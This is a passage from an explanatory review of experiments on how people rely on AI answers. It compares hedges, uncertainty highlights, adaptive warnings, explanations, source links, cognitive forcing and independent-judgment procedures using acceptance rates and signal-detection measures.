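A hedge can also help by prompting people to check. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) followed the method of an earlier experiment. In that experiment, 404 Americans answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could consult any source. Most saw an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. For one group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, the hedges were impersonal, such as "It's unclear, but it seems". The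 hedges appeared at random on right and wrong answers.

In the table, users who gave the same answer as the AI are counted as accepting its answer. The d′ and c values are rough calculations from group averages.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who saw no AI answers | 78% | 35% | 1.15 | −0.20 |
| AI never hedged | 89% | 67% | 0.76 | −0.82 |
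| "I'm not sure" group: answers without a hedge | 92% | 56% | 1.26 | −0.79 |
| "I'm not sure" group: answers with a hedge | 89% | 48% | 1.29 | −0.59 |
| "It's unclear" group: answers without a hedge | 95% | 67% | 1.18 | −1.04 |
| "It's unclear" group: answers with a hedge | 83% | 52% | 0.91 | −0.50 |

Within the "I'm not sure" group, a hedge made people more cautious about that answer but barely changed d′, as one would expect from a hedge that carries no information. Yet this group was more discerning than people whose AI never hedged, even on answers without a hedge. Perhaps the occasional hedges reminded them to look things up. They reported searching the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others.

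The people in the first row never saw the AI's answers, yet their agreement with them looks almost as discerning because they had done their own research. They got 74% of the questions right, compared with 73% in the "I'm not sure" group and 64% when the AI never hedged. The hedges mostly undid the harm from an unreliable AI, but didn't make people more accurate than those who worked without it.

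### Highlighting the doubtful parts

A highlight can show which part of an answer to check. The clearest success comes from *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), in which people used an AI search tool to compare the cargo space and length of cars. In the first experiment, the tool tended to give the wrong cargo space for one large SUV. Only 47% of the tool's users got that comparison right, compared with 93% of people using an ordinary search engine. The cargo space it gave was implausibly small, but nobody who received that figure searched for the car's cargo space again.

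In the second experiment, some of the 120 participants saw a number in red when the model had assigned that number a probability of 50% or less. On a comparison that the tool was likely to get wrong, 53% of participants chose correctly with red highlights and 58% with red and green highlights, but only 26% with none. On the comparisons that the tool got right, accuracy was high in every group.

The highlights made people more selective about when to check. The paper counts follow-up searches by people whose first search had asked for the whole comparison. Without highlights, 2 of 19 searched again, whether the tool had been right or wrong. With highlights, 5 of 24 searched again after a right answer and 15 of 31 after a wrong one. If moving on without another search counts as acceptance, d′ rose from 0 to about 0.8. People also became more cautious, with c rising from about −1.3 to −0.4.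 Their ratings of the tool's overall reliability were not clearly lower with highlights, so the highlights don't seem to have made them distrust everything.

But the researchers made the highlights unusually accurate. They gave the model correct measurements for everything except the first search of the difficult comparison, so errors almost always had low confidence. Searching again was also free and likely to return the right figure. The experiment shows that many people will use a good highlight when checking is easy, though more than four in ten still chose wrongly.

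Highlights based on token probabilities did much worse in code. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), 30 programmers each fixed three pieces of AI-written code. One piece had no highlights, one had highlights on low-probability tokens, and one had highlights on the tokens that other programmers had tended to change when they fixed the same code. Both kinds of highlights covered about the same amount of text.

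The probability highlights often marked correct words such as "class" and "return" and missed obvious errors such as a missing capital letter. A low probability doesn't always mean a mistake, because a model may split its probability between two equally good ways to write something. Programmers kept 74% of the tokens highlighted for low probability, compared with 77% of the same tokens without highlights. When the highlights marked tokens that other programmers had tended to change, they kept 35%, compared with 54% without highlights.

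The better highlights therefore directed attention to the parts that needed work. Programmers passed 50% of the tests with these highlights, 38% with none and 30% with the probability highlights, but these differences could be due to chance. A real tool would also have to predict which parts people would change without first watching them fix the same code.

In an experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, more detailed information about an AI's uncertainty did not lead to better judgment. They asked 192 people eight medical questions and showed them AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for each answer. A second saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, and a third saw darker shading on less certain words. A control group saw no uncertainty information.

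Of the three displays, only the shading made people agree with the AI more often. The other two made people less confident in their own final answers. None reliably improved accuracy. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, so more agreement without more accuracy suggests that the shading increased blanket trust, leading people to accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones.

The diagram of reasoning steps also led people to do less checking of their own, such as searching the internet or opening the links provided. They may have treated the scores as a substitute for evidence, although the scores came from the same model as the answer.

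Villavicencio and colleagues did not select answers for the accuracy of their uncertainty scores, because they wanted to reflect how current methods behave. Inaccurate scores could therefore explain the lack of improvement. The displays also used different kinds of scores and graphics, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of detail.

*PaperTrail* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which marking uncertain tokens reduced over-reliance but did not reliably improve appropriate reliance. A display that only made people more cautious would have the same effect.

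### Too many flags and too few

A signal with a d′ of 1.0, set to misjudge right and wrong answers equally often, flags 69% of wrong answers and 31% of right ones. One flag in five marks a wrong answer if 10% of answers are wrong, but only one in 45 does if 1% are. One programmer in the code experiment saw so many probability highlights that he or she called them "noise" and "completely ignored" them.

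Designers can flag fewer answers, but then a weak signal misses most wrong answers. If they allow flags on only 1% of right answers, a signal with a d′ of 1.0 catches 9% of wrong answers, while one with a d′ of 2.5, roughly the estimate for Gemini 4 Carbon, catches 57%. If 1% of all answers are wrong, more than a third of the stronger signal's flags are on wrong answers. Highlights may therefore be practical with the best current models, though they weren't with older ones.

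Showing a numeric score avoids having to choose a cut-off, but people may not know what to do with the number. When the researchers showed the programmers a design with one score for a whole piece of code, one said of scores of 80% and 90%, "I don't feel too much difference". The programmer would have to debug the code either way. A score for an entire answer also doesn't show where the problem is.

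Confident errors are harder to fix. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring individual passages, warns that methods based on repeated answers report the least uncertainty when a model makes the same mistake every time. Marking such a mistake as reliable with a green highlight would be worse than leaving it unmarked, because the highlight would give a suspicious user a reason to accept it.

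*SpanUQ* also warns that readers may assume someone has checked the unhighlighted text, which resembles the implied truth effect. Some extra trust in unflagged answers is reasonable. With the evenly set signal and 10% of all answers wrong, only about 5% of the unflagged answers are wrong, but users may mistakenly assume that none are.

The code experiment was small, but it showed no sign that highlights made programmers examine the unmarked code less carefully. Programmers who saw the better highlights kept 87% of the unmarked tokens, while those who saw no highlights kept 79% of all tokens. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the second includes tokens that the highlights would have marked. The paper's other averages imply that programmers without highlights also kept about 87% of the tokens that the highlights would have left unmarked.

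In one of the coding tasks, however, the better highlights marked only one character. Removing it made the code pass the tests but left an error in a rare case. Three of the nine programmers with these highlights stopped there, as did three of ten with probability highlights and two of eleven with none. Those with the better highlights stopped sooner, after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 9.1 minutes for those with probability highlights and 7.5 for those with none. The groups are too small for this to prove much, but a larger study could look for the same pattern.

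### Warnings that respond to the user

A system could also show a warning only to people who seem to trust it too much. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot for testing this idea. It keeps two running scores from 0 to 1, one estimating how trustworthy the system is and the other how much the user trusts it, based mostly on which answers they accept and partly on their ratings.

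When the trust score exceeds the trustworthiness score by more than a margin of 0.06 to 0.08, depending on the task, the chatbot displays "Please verify the output carefully. The system can make mistakes." When the trust score falls below the trustworthiness score by more than that margin, the chatbot displays a message encouraging the user to rely on the system. Otherwise, it shows neither message.

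Fifteen people used the chatbot for tasks in hiring, finance or law, with 144 steps recorded in total. Hidden researchers planted flaws in some answers, corrected others and decided how each event should change the trustworthiness score.

The two scores differed enough to call for a message on 103 of the 144 steps (72%), so the messages were not very selective. This was partly because the researchers set the initial trustworthiness score at 0.925, the underlying model's result on a general knowledge test, while participants' initial trust averaged 0.658. Every participant therefore counted as too distrustful before seeing any answers.

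The messages also had little visible effect. When people trusted the system too much and saw only the standard warning, their trust score stayed the same on 21 of 26 steps. It also stayed the same after 16 of the 25 planted flaws. Corrected answers narrowed the gap between trust and trustworthiness all six times that trust was too high, but this was partly because the researchers raised the trustworthiness score with each correction.

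Ding and colleagues present this as a test of the system's mechanics. It can't show whether adaptive warnings work, because it had no comparison group and they did not analyze whether people accepted more right answers or fewer wrong ones. A lower trust score after a warning could reflect either blanket skepticism or discernment.

The trigger for warnings also needs work. In one session on a legal task, a planted flaw lowered the trustworthiness score from 0.925 to 0.730. The participant's trust was 0.658, which the testbed's rule counted as too low, so the flawed answer did not trigger a warning about errors. A more trusting person would have received one for the same answer. The warning therefore depends on both the answer and the user's general attitude, and only its dependence on the answer can help the user tell right answers from wrong ones.

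Using the two measurements for different purposes would make more sense. The system could use evidence about the answer to estimate how likely it is to be wrong, and the user's past behavior to decide how high that likelihood must be before it shows a warning. A person who accepts nearly everything would see more warnings than one who already checks carefully, but both would see them mainly on the answers most likely to be wrong.

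## Which designs help users check an answer instead of merely doubting it?

A confidence score or highlight can show users which answers are worth checking, but it doesn't make checking easier. Other designs change how people examine an answer. They may add reasons or links, make people answer first, or show evidence without a recommendation.

In one experiment, links to good sources led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Explanations usually lead people to accept more answers, right or wrong, unless the explanations make mistakes easy to see. Making people pause, or answer before seeing the AI's answer, sometimes reduces over-reliance, but they also seem to reject some correct advice.

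### Why explanations often fail

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 Americans eight hard questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Every question came with an answer from a made-up AI called Theta, and half the answers were wrong. Some answers stood alone, while others came with a one-paragraph explanation, three links to sources, or both. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta. The d′ and c values are rough calculations from those averages.

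| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| With links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

Two of the d′ values are negative because the researchers chose questions that most pilot participants got wrong, so the wrong answers seemed more plausible from the start. The changes between rows are more informative than the values themselves.

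Kim and colleagues found that explanations led people to accept more right answers and more wrong ones, with no reliable difference between the two increases. People rated Theta's justifications for wrong answers as highly as those for right ones, at 5.5 out of 7. They would have asked a follow-up question about 65% of the wrong answers that came without an explanation, but only 28% of those that came with one.

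*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets people verify the answer. In its main example, an AI reports that a maze has a path to the exit. A person can confirm this only by solving the maze, but if the AI highlights the path, the person can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. Finding a path may require an exhaustive search, whereas the time it takes to check one grows only with its length. This check can confirm the AI's answer but not refute it, because another path may exist even if the highlighted one crosses a wall.

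Most explanations that researchers have tested describe how an AI reached its answer rather than help users check it. For example, an AI that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend may list the features that most influenced its prediction, such as age or earlier arrests. Even a perfectly accurate list doesn't show whether the prediction is right. For many such tasks, no explanation could, because nobody can know the outcome yet.

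Fok and Weld sorted 29 tests from earlier studies by whether the AI's explanations let people verify its answers. In all five tests where they did, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. The same was true in three of the other 24 tests, but in those three, people working with the AI also outperformed both without explanations. The sorting may slightly exaggerate the pattern, because Fok and Weld already knew the results when they did it.

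Other evidence suggests that the effort of checking matters. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), which summarizes earlier research, explanations reduced over-reliance across five studies with 731 people only when checking took less effort than doing the task. In the two experiments in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Some saw only part of the AI's explanation, which was meant to make them think harder. People who saw the full explanation, which made a route easier to check, accepted the fewest wrong suggestions. People who saw part of it accepted more, but still fewer than people who saw no explanation.

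### Links and contradictions

When Kim and colleagues added links to a bare answer, users accepted right answers 6 percentage points more often and wrong answers 10 points less often. This is good evidence that the links improved discernment and didn't just make users more or less cautious.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link, and people opened a source for only about 28% of the bare answers that had them. If links had no effect on people who didn't open them, those who did must account for the whole improvement, and would have accepted about 89% of right answers and 42% of wrong ones, a d′ of about 1.4. That may not be true, because some participants wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. The estimate also assumes that people who clicked were otherwise typical. Still, it suggests that checking was very effective and that the difficulty was getting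 people to do it.

The links were also unusually good. Kim and colleagues found that the sources were real and relevant and tended to be accurate, even when Theta's answer was wrong, so a reader who opened one had a fair chance of finding the mistake. Forty-five participants wrote that they had overruled Theta when a source contradicted it. Links to invented pages, or to pages that repeat the AI's mistake, could have the opposite effect. Even with these sources, people's average confidence in their own answers rose from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7 when Theta was wrong.

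Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. An explanation like this makes verification possible in Fok and Weld's sense, because it contains the figures that refute its claim. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones.

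The contradictions arose by chance in three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways. None of the explanations for right answers contradicted itself, so nobody knows whether people would also reject a right answer because of a slip in its explanation.

### Pausing or answering first

Some designs interrupt people to try to make them think, an approach researchers call cognitive forcing. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), an influential early experiment, asked 199 people to look at photographs of meals and replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested a replacement, but it picked the wrong ingredient for 3 of every 12 meals.

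Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click a button to see them, wait 30 seconds, or answer first and then decide whether to change their answer. These three forcing designs did about equally well, so the table combines them. It shows how often people chose the right ingredient to remove. The first column of figures is calculated from the other two.

| | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
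|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40% | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 72% | 8% | 56% |
| Forcing designs | 67% | 27% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct choices when the AI was wrong, and cut the share of people who followed its wrong suggestions from 64% to 48%. But overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that people made worse use of the AI when it was right. If choosing the right ingredient counts as accepting a right suggestion, d′ rose from about 0.2 to 0.5 and c from about −0.5 to −0.2. Forcing therefore seems to have produced both some discernment and some blanket skepticism.

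By these figures, forcing leads to about 5 fewer correct choices per 100 right suggestions and 19 more per 100 wrong ones. It would therefore improve accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about a fifth of the time. If the AI is wrong one time in twenty, people would do better to see its suggestion immediately, unless accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* describes an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, and three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on their judgments. *Who Does What?* cites research in which forcing made people defer to automation more. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* notes earlier findings that people who enjoy effortful thinking gain more from forcing, though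 they may need it least.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested prompts that ask users to think in a particular way. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-generated plan and draft. Three of the plans contained a planted error. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to choose the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed. A third group did both, and the rest only clicked "Proceed".

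People prompted to look for assumptions missed the fewest errors, and people prompted to imagine a failed step missed the most. Neither group differed reliably from people who saw no prompt. The prompts also didn't reliably change how often people objected to drafts that were fine. But participants found the less effective prompt more helpful, so asking users which design they like is a poor way to choose one.

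When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the ranking of the four groups reversed, and the people who looked for assumptions gave the least accurate feedback. Other results also reversed. People did worse on tasks with errors in the simple averages but better in the adjusted analysis. Most likely, the adjusted analysis counted accurate responses as inaccurate and vice versa. If so, looking for assumptions did help compared with no prompt, but someone needs to check the data before relying on that result.

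Showing users a second opinion can also make them reconsider an AI's answer. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) found that always showing one beside the AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, whether it came from a person or another AI. When people could choose to request another person's opinion, under-reliance sometimes did not increase. This may be because people who request a second opinion presumably have a reason to doubt that particular answer, while seeing one every time may lead them to doubt every answer.

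Answering first is also impractical when users see an AI answer they didn't request. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that search engines increasingly show AI summaries by default, often before users have formed their own view.

### Evidence without a recommendation

A more radical design leaves out the AI's answer and only helps people examine the evidence. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) compared this design with ordinary recommendations in an experiment with 290 people in Britain. Participants judged whether a given theme was present in each set of 16 words, some of which were misleading.

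One group had no AI. Three groups saw a recommendation from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. One of these saw the recommendation alone, another saw it with an explanation, and the third had a tool for exploring other interpretations. The last group could explore the evidence and its uncertainties but saw no recommendation.

The groups did not differ reliably in accuracy or in d′, which measures how well people told puzzles with the theme from puzzles without it. But they differed in c, which measures how much evidence people needed before saying the theme was present, not how readily they accepted the AI's advice. Benk and Miller estimate that c was 1.16 without AI, 0.19 lower with a plain recommendation, and 0.34 lower with a recommendation and an explanation. When people explored the evidence without a recommendation, c was not reliably different from its value without AI.

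Accuracy can hide such a shift because it combines both kinds of mistake. Suppose a person with a d′ of 1 judges 200 puzzles, half of which contain the theme.

| | Themes missed | Themes wrongly reported | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI (c = 1.16) | 75 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 121 of 200 |
| Recommendation with explanation (c = 0.82) | 63 of 100 | 9 of 100 | 128 of 200 |

Accuracy rises by less than 4 percentage points, which an experiment with 20 puzzles per person could easily fail to detect. But the number of wrongly reported themes nearly doubles. Benk and Miller compare the task to a forensic analyst's search for a suspect, where each false report could mean accusing an innocent person.

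They call the shift a "hidden bias" and call for designs that keep people's standards of evidence stable. But a stable standard isn't necessarily a good one. People without AI were so strict that, in this example, they missed three out of four themes. If both mistakes are equally bad and half of the puzzles contain the theme, the best c is 0, and the AI's recommendations moved people closer to it. The objection to designs that make recommendations is that they changed people's standard without anyone deciding that it should change.

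Exploring the evidence also took longer, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle compared with 28.9 for a plain recommendation. Benk and Miller don't report responses to right and wrong recommendations separately, so their results don't show which design made the AI's errors easier to catch.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models as overseers of an AI's work and found that more detailed accounts of the AI's working steps led some of them to reject more correct work. The result may not apply to people.

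### Combining independent judgments

Another approach avoids asking people to judge an AI's advice, which they often do poorly. Berger and colleagues propose that a person and an AI each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person, who also sees no AI advice, decides between the two.

Berger and colleagues simulated this procedure with the ten datasets described earlier by pairing the recorded judgments of people who had worked without advice. The procedure was more accurate than giving people AI advice in every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with an average of 4.45.

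The gain comes from cases where the first person and the AI disagree. On average, the AI was right and the person wrong in 21 of every 100 cases, and the reverse was true in 13.

| | Cases per 100 | A second person gets right | A person who sees the advice gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong | 21 | 14.9 | 7.1 |
| AI wrong, first person right | 13 | 6.1 | 10.4 |
| Total | 34 | 21.0 | 17.5 |

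People who see the AI's advice mostly keep their first answer, which helps when the AI is wrong. But when they disagree with the AI, it is right more often than they are. In the cases where it is right, a second person with no first answer to defend sides with it twice as often as they do.

If everyone's mistakes are independent, a formula gives the accuracy of the procedure. Let h be the chance that a person is right and a the chance that the AI is right. The final answer is right if both people are right, or if one of them is right and so is the AI:

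accuracy = h² + 2ah(1 − h)

If people are right 70% of the time, the AI is right 77% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the procedure is right 81% of the time. Berger and colleagues' formula for advice gives 75%, using the rates at which people adopted opposing advice in these datasets. The real advantage was smaller, partly because people and AI tend to fail on the same cases. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person was right only 47% of the time.

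The procedure works badly when people can't do the task themselves. In the hotel-review dataset, people working alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87% of the time, so a second person's answer was barely better than chance. In three versions of that experiment, people who saw advice with explanations or examples did better than the procedure. The procedure was more accurate in 11 of the 16 tests with explained advice, about equal in two and less accurate in those three.

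The procedure can also be less accurate than the AI alone. By the formula, it beats the AI only while the AI's odds of being right are lower than the square of a person's odds. If people are right 80% of the time, their odds are 4 to 1, so the AI's odds must be below 16 to 1, or about 94% accuracy. If people are right 70% of the time, the limit is about 84%. Shared mistakes lower these limits further. The procedure will therefore raise accuracy on fewer tasks as AI systems improve, though an organization may still want people involved so that somebody is accountable.

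The other drawback is that the procedure needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. A hospital could assign this role to its senior specialists, who would then see only the disputed cases. A person asking a chatbot a question at home usually has no second person to ask, and often has no initial answer of their own.

### Who is able to check?

A link or a piece of evidence helps only people who can use it. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who knew more about this kind of puzzle were better at judging the evidence (a higher d′), but their knowledge did not affect how much evidence they required (c).

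Experts can also fail to correct an AI's mistake when it is plainly visible. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a mark of 5 out of 10 for a student's exercise. The exercise had five parts, and the teachers could see which were correct. The suggested mark was too harsh if four parts were correct, which deserved an 8, and too lenient if only one was, which deserved a 2. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI had.

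When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers' own marks missed the fair mark by an average of 1.4 points if the suggestion came from a colleague and 1.6 if it came from an AI. Goulas and colleagues report that the gap was 22% larger with the AI label after adjusting for differences between teachers, while the raw averages differ by about 14%. When the suggested mark was too lenient, teachers missed the fair mark by an average of 1.9 points with a colleague's suggestion and 1.8 with an AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

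The AI label seems to have mattered less than the suggested mark. Even when teachers thought a colleague had given the harsh mark, their errors averaged almost half the original three-point mistake, although finding the fair mark took only simple arithmetic. But every teacher saw a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how accurately they would have marked the exercise without one. Every suggestion was also wrong, so the experiment can't distinguish discernment from blanket distrust.

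The extra deference to harsh AI marks appeared mainly among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Some of these group differences are uncertain, but they don't support the idea that familiarity with technology makes people better at overseeing it.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that a harsh mark made the AI seem competent. That explanation is doubtful, because teachers gave their opinions of the grader only after choosing a mark, and on average they rated even a harsh AI as less able than a human colleague.

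### When the AI does the checking

An AI can do the checking for people instead of helping them check. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects people's own skill. Over four weeks, 67 people attended three online sessions. In each, they judged whether four news items, each a picture with a headline, were real or AI-generated, and then discussed the items with a chatbot that could search the web. They then judged the same items again, followed by new items without the chatbot.

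With the chatbot, accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points. People changed a wrong initial verdict in 81% of conversations and kept a right one in 99%. But the researchers had removed the items that the AI misjudged in testing, so people could do well without discernment, just by following it.

When people no longer had the chatbot's help, their accuracy on new items fell from session to session and was 15.3 percentage points lower in the last session than in the first. Almost all of the decline came from mistaking fake items for real ones, while accuracy on real items hardly changed. People therefore became worse at telling real items from fake ones and more likely to accept an item as real.

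The evidence that the chatbot caused this is weak, because no comparison group did the same tasks without it. People may have grown tired or bored, or the fakes in the last session may have been harder. Accuracy at the start of each session, before people used the chatbot, is a better measure of lasting skill. It fell by 6.8 points over the four weeks, with a margin of error of about 8.5, so the true change could be a serious loss or none at all. The study shows more clearly that people didn't learn to spot fakes from 12 conversations about them.

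One possible reason is that the chatbot usually argued for a verdict. In an exploratory analysis, people recognized more fakes on their own, before using the AI, where the chatbot tended to ask guiding questions (a correlation of 0.46). They recognized fewer where it gave away the answer at the start (−0.31). During the conversations, guiding questions were associated with slightly lower accuracy, though this could be due to chance. Making people do their own checking might therefore teach them more but correct fewer of their mistakes at the time. These correlations come from only 48 data points and many comparisons, and the chatbot may simply have asked more questions of people who were already reasoning well.
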